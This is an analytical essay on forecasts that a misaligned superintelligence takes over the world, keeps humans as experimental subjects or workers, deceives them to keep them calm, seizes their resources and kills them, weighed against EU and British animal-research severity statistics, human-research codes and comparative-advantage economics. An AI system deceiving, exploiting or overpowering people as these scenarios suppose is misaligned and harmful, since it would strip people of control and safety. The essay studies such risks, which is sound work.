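# Humans as Experimental Subjects of a Superintelligence: How Bad It Could Be and Whether People Could Gain

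## What is being claimed, and the questions that decide it

Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence expect a machine far more capable than any person to take control of the world, keep some humans alive, experiment on them, and kill them once it has learned what it needs. Their forecasts differ greatly in how unpleasant this would be, ranging from people living in comfort and suspecting nothing until they die to the machine deliberately tormenting them.

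The machine in the forecast is a superintelligence: a system that exceeds humans in every capacity that matters for getting results, including research, planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks for slightly less in a definition that Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes. For Bostrom it is enough that an intellect greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The forecast also needs the system to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or people in general would want. Spite is not required. A misaligned system might be after something that has nothing to do with people at all. (Talk of what such a system "wants" is shorthand for the outcomes its choices steer towards, and carries no claim that it feels anything.)

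Many of the arguments depend on the distinction between valuing something terminally, which means wanting it for itself, and valuing it instrumentally, which means wanting it as a means to something else. A researcher usually values a rat instrumentally, as an experimental subject (a being that someone keeps or uses to learn from, whether or not it consents). Unlike terminal interest, instrumental interest ends as soon as something else serves the purpose better.

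The harshest versions of the forecast are suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of an outcome with far more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far. Such an outcome may be worse than extinction. Most people would consider it a catastrophe if a superintelligence kept humanity as contented pets, but that would not be an s-risk. A single laboratory with a thousand wretched people in it would be horrible, but it would not be an s-risk either.

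### Dogs, ants, pigs and rats

The comparison with animals is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought we would probably be better off that way, because people mostly treat their animals kindly out of dependence on them, and machines would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction. But he recognised that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine on Earth. Butler returned to the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the complaint is that too many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future".

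The best-known version comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon replied that he could, very easily, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". His line about rooting for the machines answered a different question, about whether strong chess computers depressed him. People usually quote the two remarks as one, which makes him sound as if he were cheering for our subjection. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents the dogs remark as a warning in its headline but interprets it as companionship in its text. The companionship reading is closer to the question he was answering. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* also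 records that he doubted machines would take over.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was gloomier in 1970. Sparrow quotes him as saying that humans would survive only as long as the computers let them, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

Whoever picks an animal is also picking a motive for the stronger party, often without noticing.

| Comparison | Motive | What keeps the weaker party alive | What ends the arrangement |
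|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other pets | Affection | The owner likes having them | The liking fades |
| Ants | Indifference | They are out of the way | Somebody builds a road |
| Livestock and bees | Extraction | They yield something | The harvest, or a cheaper source |
| Laboratory animals | Curiosity | They can answer a question | The study ends, or another method answers it |

Most writers on AI risk attribute the danger to indifference rather than malice. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives three examples. People cage pigs because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Nobody building a motorway hesitates over an anthill. He also cites Bostrom's example, in which well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth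 and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

I̶n̶d̶i̶f̶f̶e̶r̶e̶n̶c̶e̶ covers two quite different situations here, though.

If the danger is indifference, cruelty for its own sake is unlikely, but quick death and prolonged use both remain possible. A motorway builder has no use for ants, so they die quickly, while a pig farmer has little concern for how pigs feel but a great deal of use for them, so they live long managed lives. The rat forecast resembles the pigs' case. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* uses the farm as its model for this reason, as a case where the stronger party never came to value the weaker one's welfare and the weaker one can no longer do anything about it.

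Eden also suggests that indifference may grow with the gap in intelligence. He gives no evidence beyond the examples, and the idea doesn't fit well with how people treat animals. Differences in intelligence don't explain why people keep dogs as pets and pigs in cages.

Goodwill might not be enough either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer reverses the ant comparison by asking what it would take for humans to serve ants' interests. He argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions.

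### The hive with one bad day

The gentle version of the forecast resembles an old form of beekeeping. Keepers in much of Europe once housed a colony in a straw basket, left it to forage and breed through the summer, and in autumn burned sulphur beneath it to kill the bees and take the honey. Until then, the colony had shelter and very little interference. A superintelligence would likewise house and feed people well for its own purposes, and kill them when those purposes ended.

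Defenders of animal-friendly farming use the same picture. Deininger (2022) describes their position as the view that the animals live happy lives apart from the "one bad day" of slaughter. Adams, in *The Inherently Bad Logic of the "Only One Bad Day" Claim*, objects that a bad day is one you later look back on, which a slaughtered animal cannot do. She also doubts that the other days are good, citing overgrown hooves on concrete and an infection that an organic farm would not treat with antibiotics. Both objections apply to people too. Death takes away all the days that would have followed, and anyone who claims that the captivity is pleasant has to show it.

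Beekeepers also killed their colonies partly because of their equipment. Once they had hives with removable frames, they could take surplus honey and leave the colony alive, and most of them did. A comfortable captivity therefore ends in killing only if the keeper's purpose requires deaths, or if the captives take more resources to keep than they are worth once the keeper has what it wanted. Better technique can remove the first reason, but it can also make the captives unnecessary.

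### Why keeping people needs a reason

The main alternative to all of this is that the system kills everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives three reasons a truly indifferent system would do so. Living things contain energy it could use for something else. If it left them alone and captured the sun's output instead, the Earth would freeze. And people who built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival.

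Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by pointing to horses. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them. Cows are still useful because nobody can yet turn their parts into something better than a cow, but a superintelligence could presumably do the equivalent with humans.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain. He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50%, mostly through conflict between AI systems or through a weaker AI that can't contain people any other way. Soares granted that a system might well care slightly about something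 resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved copy, which he counts as our death.

Both men think humans will survive only if someone or something wants them around, but they disagree about how easily such a small preference arises. Christiano's argument is also less comforting than it first looks, because the preference that keeps us alive could as easily be curiosity as kindness.

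Some outcomes fall between being killed and being experimented on. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes how systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence could replace people wholesale. This could happen without anyone setting out to kill them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats survival without control as the default, and argues that a system which kept humanity at all would have no reason to do it badly within the resources it set aside. That seems right if the system keeps people for their own sake, but if it keeps them for data, it would aim for good data, and their comfort would matter only where it affected the results.

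### Five questions

The rat forecast is really several claims stacked together, and they are easier to judge one at a time.

1. **Does the system want our effort?** Butler's case for kindness rested on this, and Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents a modern version, in which humans are too useful to discard. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* puts humans in the position of bees, whose keepers have an incentive to look after them, and adds that a merely possible future benefit might be enough. If the answer is no, the farm and the hive lose most of their force as models, but the laboratory doesn't.

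2. **Does it want to study us?** If it wants neither our effort nor knowledge of us, only fondness or something like Christiano's stray preference is left to keep anyone alive, and death or displacement becomes the likelier outcome.

3. **Does it need living people for the study?** It might learn what it wants from records, or from simulated subjects, which are computed models of people ranging from a statistical predictor of answers up to a full copy of a mind. If those suffice, the case for keeping human bodies collapses. The ethical worry may not, since a full copy might suffer too.

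4. **How would it treat them?** Only here does severity come in, meaning how much pain, distress or lasting harm a subject undergoes. The answer depends on what the research requires and on whether anything makes the system care about the cost to the subject.

5. **Could they gain?** Good treatment doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on what would have happened to them otherwise.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the answers narrow the range. Suppose you give a 40% chance that a misaligned superintelligence wants to study humans, and a 25% chance that it needs living ones if it does. The chance that it keeps people as experimental subjects is then 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. If you think a fifth of those cases would involve severe treatment, the chance of that is 2%. People often find a story more likely when it includes a vivid laboratory scene, but each added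 detail can only lower its probability. Even a 2% chance of something dreadful can deserve a lot of attention, though. The 2% also covers only research, and a system that wanted people for their work could treat them badly too.

### Better off than what?

People who say that humans might do well under a superintelligence often use different baselines. Some compare the outcome with being dead, and others compare it with the world in which nobody built the system. Only a life better than life in that world counts as an upside.

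If a superintelligence takes over, keeps a forty-year-old woman comfortably for fifteen years, and then kills her, she has gained fifteen years compared with dying on the day of the takeover. But if she could otherwise have expected another forty ordinary years, she has lost twenty-five compared with a world without the system, along with whatever captivity took from her. A gain on the first comparison doesn't imply a gain on the second. If the system torments her for those fifteen years, she may well be worse off than in either alternative.

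A third comparison comes from farming. Deininger quotes the philosopher Tatjana Višak describing the argument that farmed animals would not exist if people didn't eat them, and that a pleasant life seems better than none. Whether or not the argument holds for animals, it could apply only to people the system breeds after it arrives, not to those already alive.

Sparrow draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit to raise a problem that would remain even if the system kept people in comfort. For Pettit, one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A kind owner's pet is still at the owner's mercy. On this view, even the best-kept human has lost freedom compared with a world in which the system never existed. Pettit's definition doesn't determine how much that loss weighs against, say, a much longer and healthier life.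 The loss hardly counts when the alternative is death, since the dead have no freedom. Which comparison to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to build the system needs to compare life under it with a world without it, while someone already living under it may have only death as the alternative.

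## Grading the treatment: what animal laboratories show

Laboratories in Europe have to record how much their animals suffer, so anyone who takes the rat comparison literally can look up how much suffering it predicts. Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), researchers put every procedure into one of four severity classes, based on the worst effect an individual animal is likely to experience after they have done what they can to make the procedure less harsh.

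| Class | What the animal is likely to experience | Example | Uses in the EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Nothing, because it never wakes from the anaesthetic | A surgeon practises on an anaesthetised pig and kills it before it wakes | 250,771 (3.1%) |
| Mild | Brief mild pain or distress, or no significant harm | An MRI scan under sedation | 4,192,231 (51.9%) |
| Moderate | Brief moderate pain, or mild pain that lasts | Abdominal surgery with painkillers afterwards | 2,930,132 (36.3%) |
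| Severe | Severe pain, or moderate pain that lasts | Electric shocks that the animal cannot escape | 703,461 (8.7%) |

The Directive gives no example for the non-recovery class, so the pig is only an illustration. The counts come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026), which covers 8.08 million uses of animals in research, testing, routine production and teaching. The share of uses classed as severe has fallen slowly, from 10.9% in 2018.

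A procedure's severity class depends largely on how long it lasts and how much control the animal has. Withholding food from an adult rat for less than a day can count as mild, but withholding it for 48 hours is moderate. A painful stimulus can be mild if the animal can avoid it, while inescapable shocks that teach it to stop trying to escape are severe. Briefly caging a rat alone is mild, but prolonged complete isolation is severe for a dog or a monkey. By that standard, long solitary confinement would be severe for a human even if nobody touched the prisoner.

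The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) adds a fifth class, sub-threshold, for procedures that turned out to hurt less than a competently inserted needle. Of 1.32 million experimental procedures in 2025, 17% were sub-threshold, 4% non-recovery, 49% mild, 29% moderate and 1.3% severe, with the severe share down from 3.4% in 2024.

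About one animal use in eleven was severe in the EU and Norway, compared with about one experimental procedure in 75 in Britain. Some of that gap reflects different kinds of work. The European Commission warns against comparing its member states because a country that does a lot of safety testing will report more severe uses than one that mostly trains students. Since the rate of severe treatment depends on the work being done, neither figure can serve as the probability that a human subject would suffer severely.

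### Reading one end as the whole

Two British organisations responded to the 2025 figures on the day they were published. Hobson's *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2026), written for a group that defends animal research, stated near the top that 81% of procedures were sub-threshold or mild. Animal Aid's *Millions of animals harmed in British laboratories* (2026) described restrained monkeys, pigs with deep wounds and 11,213 tests of lethal doses or concentrations, and called the practice "industrialised torture".

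Both used the same official count. The 81% includes 1.22 million procedures for breeding genetically altered animals, most of which caused no measurable suffering. For experiments alone, the figure is 66%. The lethal tests made up less than 1% of experiments. Neither headline shows that 380,935 experiments were classed as moderate, the category that includes most surgery.

People make the same mistake with the forecast about humans. When they hear "laboratory rats", some picture a warm cage with regular meals and others picture the shock grid. Judging by the statistics, much of what laboratory animals go through falls between the two, such as having operations or injections, feeling ill for a few days, and recovering.

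### Death hardly counts

Severity classes measure suffering, and a painless death involves very little. The Home Office doesn't report killing separately. It counts what the animal experiences while dying toward the procedure's severity, so a mouse that has one blood sample taken and is then painlessly killed can be classed as mild. The clearest example is the non-recovery class, in which every animal dies without having felt the procedure.

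Researchers usually kill their animals when a study ends. Under European Union law, a vet or another competent person decides whether to keep an animal alive, but it must be killed if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. The law lets countries allow rehoming if the animal is healthy enough and poses no danger. Leiden University says it also kills some animals that were never in a study because no experiment could use them, for instance because they have the wrong genes. A human population bred for research could also include people no experiment could use.

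The British assessments also leave out harm from cages and transport, whereas European researchers have to consider restrictions on housing when they classify a procedure. For a human captive, the confinement might well be worse than anything that happened in the laboratory.

Researchers set humane endpoints for their studies, which the British animal charity RSPCA's *Humane Endpoints* defines as limits to the suffering an animal can experience within a procedure. When an animal reaches this limit, researchers kill it, remove it from the study or relieve its pain. NC3Rs' *Humane endpoints*, from Britain's national centre for reducing and replacing animal use, lists signs that can mark the limit, including body temperature, weight, blood oxygen and how much an animal explores.

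A team testing whether a drug saves mice from an infection could wait and count the deaths. If earlier work has shown that mice below a certain body temperature almost never recover, the team can instead kill each mouse when it reaches that temperature and get the same answer with many fewer hours of suffering. Such methods are called humane, often only because the animal dies sooner.

A test's severity class can depend on when the test is stopped. The Directive lists forced swimming to exhaustion as severe. British laboratories reported 93 forced swim tests on mice in 2025, all classed as moderate, and more than half of them were memory tests in a water maze.

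### Replacement, reduction, refinement

Most modern rules on animal research go back to *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, published in 1959 by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch. They proposed three principles. Replacement means using no animals where another method will answer the question, reduction means using as few as the question allows, and refinement means causing less suffering to the animals still used. The European Union put all three in the first article of the Directive. Humane endpoints are a form of refinement. Norecopa, a Norwegian organisation that promotes the three principles, treats these endpoints in its *Humane endpoints* as something researchers should keep improving.

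Reduction and refinement can conflict. A laboratory could halve the number of animals it uses by using each one twice, but each animal would then endure more. European Union law therefore restricts reuse. The earlier procedures must normally have been no worse than moderate, the animal must have fully recovered, and the next procedure can't be severe. A superintelligence with few people to study would have the same incentive to reuse them, but might not be bound by such a restriction.

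All three principles also apply only as far as they don't compromise the result. Researchers must choose the least harmful procedure, but only from those most likely to give satisfactory results. They can withhold an anaesthetic if it is incompatible with the purpose of the study, unless a serious injury may cause severe pain. The Directive bans severe pain that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved, but a safeguard clause allows exceptions.

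### What makes a procedure severe

Some questions can't be studied without causing suffering. A researcher can't find the dose that kills half a group of mice without making many of them very ill. In the EU and Norway in 2023, 61% of rodent uses in tests for lethal doses or concentrations were severe, compared with 0.1% of uses in higher education. Research on despair, pain or the effects of isolation has the same problem, because the researcher is trying to observe the distress itself.

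Often, though, the severity comes from the method. To make antibodies by the ascites method, laboratories grow antibody-producing cells in a mouse's abdomen and drain off the fluid that collects there. According to the European Commission, 95.1% of those uses were severe, compared with 0.2% when laboratories produced antibodies from animals in other ways. France accounts for nearly all of the ascites work. The Home Office recorded none in Britain in 2025 and notes that there is an animal-free way to make the antibodies.

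The botulinum toxin test shows that people can keep using a harsh method after a gentler one becomes available. Manufacturers have to check the strength of every batch of the toxin, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles. In the traditional test, described in Utrecht University's *Safety of Botulinum Toxin Still Tested on Thousands of Mice Each Year*, staff inject about 100 mice with different doses and watch them sicken for three or four days. Some become paralysed or struggle to breathe. Cruelty Free International's *Non-animal test can save thousands of mice* adds that about half die and staff kill the survivors. Tests on cells have existed for more than a decade.

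The Utrecht researchers looked at why companies still applied to use mice. Some wanted a backup in case the cell test failed, or a way to compare the two tests. Others sold to countries that still required the mouse test, were waiting for approval of their cell test, or hadn't developed one. These reasons are mostly about cost, caution and paperwork, not a wish to hurt mice. Because of them, companies still use an estimated 100,000 or more mice a year in batch potency tests.

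An importing country's regulations can keep the mouse test in use, while regulators elsewhere are trying to end it. Cruelty Free International reports that the body that sets European medicine standards is working to phase out the test, and that the British government has promised to stop its use for these products by the end of 2027.

Hobson quotes a colleague who says that severe outcomes in British regulatory tests fell from more than 35,000 in 2024 to about 3,500 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of mice in British batch potency tests fell from 52,213 to 412. He doesn't yet know how much of this is due to replacement and how much to work moving overseas. If the work moved, the British figures overstate how much conditions have improved for mice.

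### The rules for human subjects

Research on people follows different rules. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the trial of German doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It makes voluntary consent essential and lets the subject stop the experiment. It also forbids experiments when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves.

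The 1979 Belmont Report, written by a commission that the US Congress set up, rests on respect for persons, doing good while limiting harm, and distributing burdens and benefits fairly. It followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, holds that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests.

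Animal law requires researchers to cause as little harm as the purpose of the study allows, whereas the human codes put the subject first and may forbid a study altogether. Nobody could get approval to find a lethal dose by poisoning a hundred people, however useful the result, but researchers can apply to do this with mice.

A human in a superintelligence's laboratory would have, at best, the legal status of a laboratory animal. People could still say no, but their refusal would matter only if the system took it into account.

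Being able to speak doesn't guarantee much protection either. The prisoners and the men at Tuskegee could talk and belonged to the same species as the doctors who mistreated them, and the research ethics codes were written afterwards.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a laboratory rat, a person might know that they will be killed when the study ends, and would have to live with that knowledge until then. Under the European definitions, a procedure is severe if it causes long-lasting moderate distress, so the same scan followed by the same painless death could be mild for someone who suspected nothing and severe for someone who knew what was coming. A superintelligence that wanted calm subjects would therefore have a reason to lie to them.

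People's ability to communicate, however, could make experiments on them less harmful. Researchers have to infer a mouse's pain from its behaviour, but they can ask a person where it hurts, what she remembers or why she chose one option over another. Interviews might answer many questions that would require surgery on an animal.

People can also resist by refusing to answer, giving false answers, sabotaging equipment or organising an escape. A laboratory could respond by restraining or drugging them, which would make the treatment more severe, or by deceiving them or offering them something they wanted. A system better than humans at persuasion might seldom need force. Resistance by itself is therefore weak evidence of how harsh the treatment would be.

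The lack of a regulator seems to me the most worrying difference. Every rule in the Directive exists because people outside the laboratory cared about the animals and had power over the researchers. If a superintelligence had taken control, no such outsiders would remain, and any restraint would have to come from the system's own goals.

Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* argues that those goals could be bad because AI learns from human writing, which is full of the idea that greater intelligence entitles you to use others. It suggests that being kept for use might be more frightening than extinction. But the same writing includes Russell and Burch, the Nuremberg Code and many objections to factory farming, and knowing that a system was trained on all of it doesn't tell us which part it would act on. The article also reports Nate Soares's view that nobody knows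 how to make an AI care about us at all. That is the harder problem, because a system could know every rule on this subject without caring about any of them.

On the other hand, a superintelligence might need much less from its subjects. Several reasons for keeping the botulinum test would not apply to a superintelligence, since it would have no foreign regulator to satisfy and could presumably develop a new test with little effort. It might still want living subjects to check the new method against the old one. With better instruments it could learn more from each person, and computer models might replace some of the subjects.

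The system could need fewer people per study and still use more people overall. If it needed a tenth as many for each study but ran a thousand times as many studies, it would use a hundred times as many.

I expect the system would use gentler methods wherever they gave equally good data without taking more resources. Severe treatment would be more likely where the system was studying distress itself, or where relieving distress would take more resources than it was willing to use. Nobody knows what share of the treatment would be severe, and neither the 8.7% nor the 1.3% can serve as an estimate.

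### Five grades instead of one

The European classes were designed for licensing one procedure at a time, so they are too narrow for comparing forecasts about humanity. They leave out the number of subjects, give little weight to death, and have no category above "severe". The scale below is invented and treats five things separately.

| Grade | Intensity | Duration | People | What they know | How it ends |
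|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observation that nobody notices | Hours | Under 1,000 | They suspect nothing | They go free in good health |
| 1 | Mild | Days or weeks | 1,000 to 1 million | They suspect something | They live out their lives in care |
| 2 | Moderate | Months | 1 million to 1 billion | They know they are subjects | The system kills them painlessly |
| 3 | Severe, as a by-product | Years or decades | 1 billion to 10 billion | They also know the procedures | They die painfully |
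| 4 | Severe, as the aim | Longer than a natural lifetime | Over 10 billion | They also know how it ends | The system keeps them alive to continue |

Suffering as the aim gets its own grade because, unlike a research question, it has no natural stopping point.

Three invented cases show how the scale works:

- **The town.** Ten thousand people live ordinary lives while a superintelligence alters prices and rumours to see how they react. They never find out. After twenty years it kills them in their sleep.
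- **The ward.** The system infects 300 people with a very painful disease and withholds treatment for two weeks. It tells them everything in advance, including that it will cure them and let them go, and then does so.
- **The cells.** The system torments a million people because it wants them to suffer. It keeps them alive for 200 years and tells them that it will never let them die.

| Case | Intensity | Duration | People | What they know | How it ends |
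|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The ward | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The cells | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Adding up the rows would be misleading. The ward would total 8 and the town 6, making the ward look worse, even though everyone in the ward goes home and everyone in the town dies. Knowing more also isn't always worse. Knowing that a cure is coming probably makes the two weeks in the ward easier to bear, while in the cells the knowledge is part of the torment.

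The grades also don't reflect scale. A European licensing officer would have to grade both the ward and the cells as severe. The ward involves 300 people for 14 days, or about 11.5 person-years of severe suffering, while the cells involve 200 million person-years, roughly 17 million times as much. Even the cells would fall short of an s-risk, because more than a hundred billion people have already lived on Earth.

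Animal laboratories offer plenty of precedent for the methods in the first two cases. Researchers watch animals that don't know they are being studied, make them ill to learn something, and kill them when the study is over. There is much less precedent for the third case, because researchers who cause severe pain nearly always do it to learn something other than how to make an animal suffer. Anyone who predicts the third case needs a separate argument for why a superintelligence would want suffering for its own sake.

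## Checking whether human effort would be worth anything to it

The most hopeful economic argument about living alongside a superintelligence comes from the English economist David Ricardo. In 1817 he showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them needs less labour to make every good. In his example, Portugal needed less labour than England to make both wine and cloth, but the two countries could still produce more in total if each specialised in one. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that was better than people at every job might still find it worthwhile to buy some of their work.

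The principle is comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in making a good if they give up less of other things to make it than anyone else would, even if they are worse at making everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, illustrates this with an imagined one-hour medical appointment. An AI doctor would produce $1,000 of value and a human doctor only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, and it makes more sense to hire the human.

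Smith argues that as AI makes the economy richer, people will pay more for its most valuable uses, so using it for anything less valuable will mean giving up more. He thinks this holds however cheap AI gets. Many readers told him AI would become too cheap for this to matter, and he thinks they missed the point.

### Trading repairs for designs

The argument is easier to check with numbers, which are invented here.

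| | Designs in a day | or repairs in a day | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| One AI instance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose the AI instance (one running copy of the system) needs ten repairs. It would have to give up ten designs to do them itself, while the human would give up only two. Both gain if the AI trades the human between two and ten designs for the repairs. If they settle on six, the human ends the day with six designs instead of two, and the AI has four more than if it had done the repairs itself.

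If many independent AIs competed for human repairers, they would bid the price up towards ten, and the humans would get nearly all of the gain. But a single system that controlled every instance could hire them for barely more than two.

If the AI became a thousand times better at both jobs, it would still give up one design for each repair, so the price would still fall between two and ten. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't remove the gain from trade, contrary to the claim that a superintelligence would be too capable to trade with us. The gain would disappear only if the AI's relative abilities changed, for instance if it could do five repairs in the time one design takes, which is the same ratio as the human's.

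### Then feed the repairer

The example so far leaves out the human's upkeep, which is the land, energy, matter and supervision that keeping a human alive takes from other uses. The resources that run one AI instance for a day yield 1,000 repairs, so 1% of them yields ten, the same as the human's daily output. If the human's upkeep takes more than that 1%, the system gets more repairs by ending the upkeep and using those resources to run more AI.

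Bargaining can't fix this, because the system would never give more than ten designs for ten repairs, and a worker whose upkeep requires the equivalent of eleven designs can't live on ten.

For the AI that is a thousand times better, the cut-off drops from 1% to 0.001%. The improvement doesn't change the gains from trade, but it makes keeping the trader alive a thousand times harder to justify. Optimists often show that the trade would be worthwhile and then assume the person survives to make it.

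A person is worth keeping for work only if their output, as a fraction of an AI instance's output, is larger than their upkeep as a fraction of the instance's upkeep. The energy needed to feed someone gives a rough sense of scale. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but crops store only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, so feeding one person takes at least ten kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land could turn that sunlight into about two kilowatts of electricity. A person who produced 1% as much as an AI instance would therefore be worth keeping only if the instance used more than 200 kilowatts, and counting housing, medicine and supervision would raise that threshold.

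### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

One reply is that a superintelligence wouldn't want our resources. In the book extract that Live Science published, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete with us for a wet planet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of reasoning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that much to leave a gap for us. For Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about $170 billion, the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence's vast resources don't mean it would give up even this small share for us, just as Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send you $77.

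You also can't easily earn the $77 by selling him a biscuit. He would have to want the biscuit, value it at more than $77, and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could use the sunlight to make what it wanted instead of buying it from people. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could make more of what the system wanted from the same amount of sunlight than the system could.

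Readers objected that rich people do spend money on things they care about. Yudkowsky agrees, but says he was refuting only the idea that the size of the solar system would protect us from a system that didn't care about us. A system that did care could run every human body on Earth on 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the planet. One commenter wanted him to answer Christiano's point about slight preferences. The sunlight comparison doesn't answer it, but any protection would then come from the preference, with or without trade.

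Yudkowsky also uses Soares's example of horses, which could still pull things after the car arrived. Smith points out that horses' food became cheaper, but city land for stables and people's time had better uses. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but disputes his explanation. Ricardo's countries owned themselves and could refuse any trade that left them worse off than being alone, but horses never had that choice. In its example, a dictator of England who conquers Portugal would still have good reason to assign wine and cloth to whoever gave up least to make them, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted. This is right, and it matters for captives because a superintelligence could use comparative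 advantage to decide which jobs to force people to do, and give them nothing beyond their upkeep.

### What trade would need

For trade to keep people alive, the resources they live on must be useless to the system or out of its reach. Bees meet this condition because they gather nectar that nobody else was going to collect, but people depend on farmland and power stations, which the system could take and use. When Smith reposted his article in 2026, he added that comparative advantage protects workers only if something limits AI without also limiting people. He now sees the danger as AI taking so much land and energy that too little is left for us, and he wants laws to prevent it.

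Dealing with people must also take little time. Buying ten repairs saves the AI instance 1% of its day, or a little over 14 minutes. If it spends longer than that explaining the job and checking the results, it loses time overall, even if the human works for free. Unlike ants, though, humans can understand an offer and keep a promise. Most of us would gladly give ants sugar to stay out of the kitchen if we could make that agreement with them. A superintelligence could also leave the supervision to a simpler program.

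Something must also limit the number of copies, because a system that can always run another instance never has to leave a job undone. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* defends the optimistic case by arguing that AI is limited by computing power, while people are limited by time. For now, computing power does limit the number of copies. The world has more than three billion workers. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

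But Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $26 in AI time this year will cost $2 next year and 15 cents the year after. Smith replies that chip factories keep getting more expensive, for reasons that have little to do with energy. That might hold back human engineers for a long time, but it is a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to stay short of chips.

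Finally, something must stop the system from taking what people have instead of trading for it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an older post, gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI would gain more by taking the 10,000 joules the human used to make the video, because it could make 500 videos with them.

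The post concludes that if the human could make 100 videos and the world then ended, the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That holds only if the AI loses about one video by failing. If failing also ended the day's trade, which saves the AI energy worth 50 videos, it would need about a one in 1,000 chance. The AI would still have a very strong incentive to try, and the incentive grows with the time it would have left to use what it seized.

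The post gives two reasons why powerful countries mostly don't treat their neighbours this way. War damages the people and infrastructure that make up much of a country's wealth, and leaders have to persuade their own public to fight. A superintelligence might have neither problem. People who still held some power might bargain for guarantees first, but then the guarantees, rather than the trade, would be protecting them.

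### What the growth models assume

Economists have built formal models of what people would earn once machines could do everything. These models assume that markets work and nobody's property is seized, so they are a generous test of whether human effort would be worth anything.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when they can do every task. Human labour stays valuable while some tasks still need it, because doing more of the other tasks is little use without them.

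Wages can collapse before every task is automated. The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital (machines, buildings and so on) for each unit of labour. In the model, labour stops being scarce once the automated share reaches capital divided by the sum of capital and labour, which is 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82%, with the starting amounts. Nearly a fifth of tasks would still need a person, but there would be more workers than those tasks required. Some people would have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage would fall to what a machine earns. Building more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps it above the automated share.

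In the mildest simulation, automation takes over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and harder tasks always remain. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. In two other simulations, machines can do every task within twenty years and within five, respectively. In both, growth eventually reaches 18% a year and wages collapse before full automation. In a fourth, a burst of automation crashes wages, but they recover around the ninth year because a long tail of difficult tasks remains.

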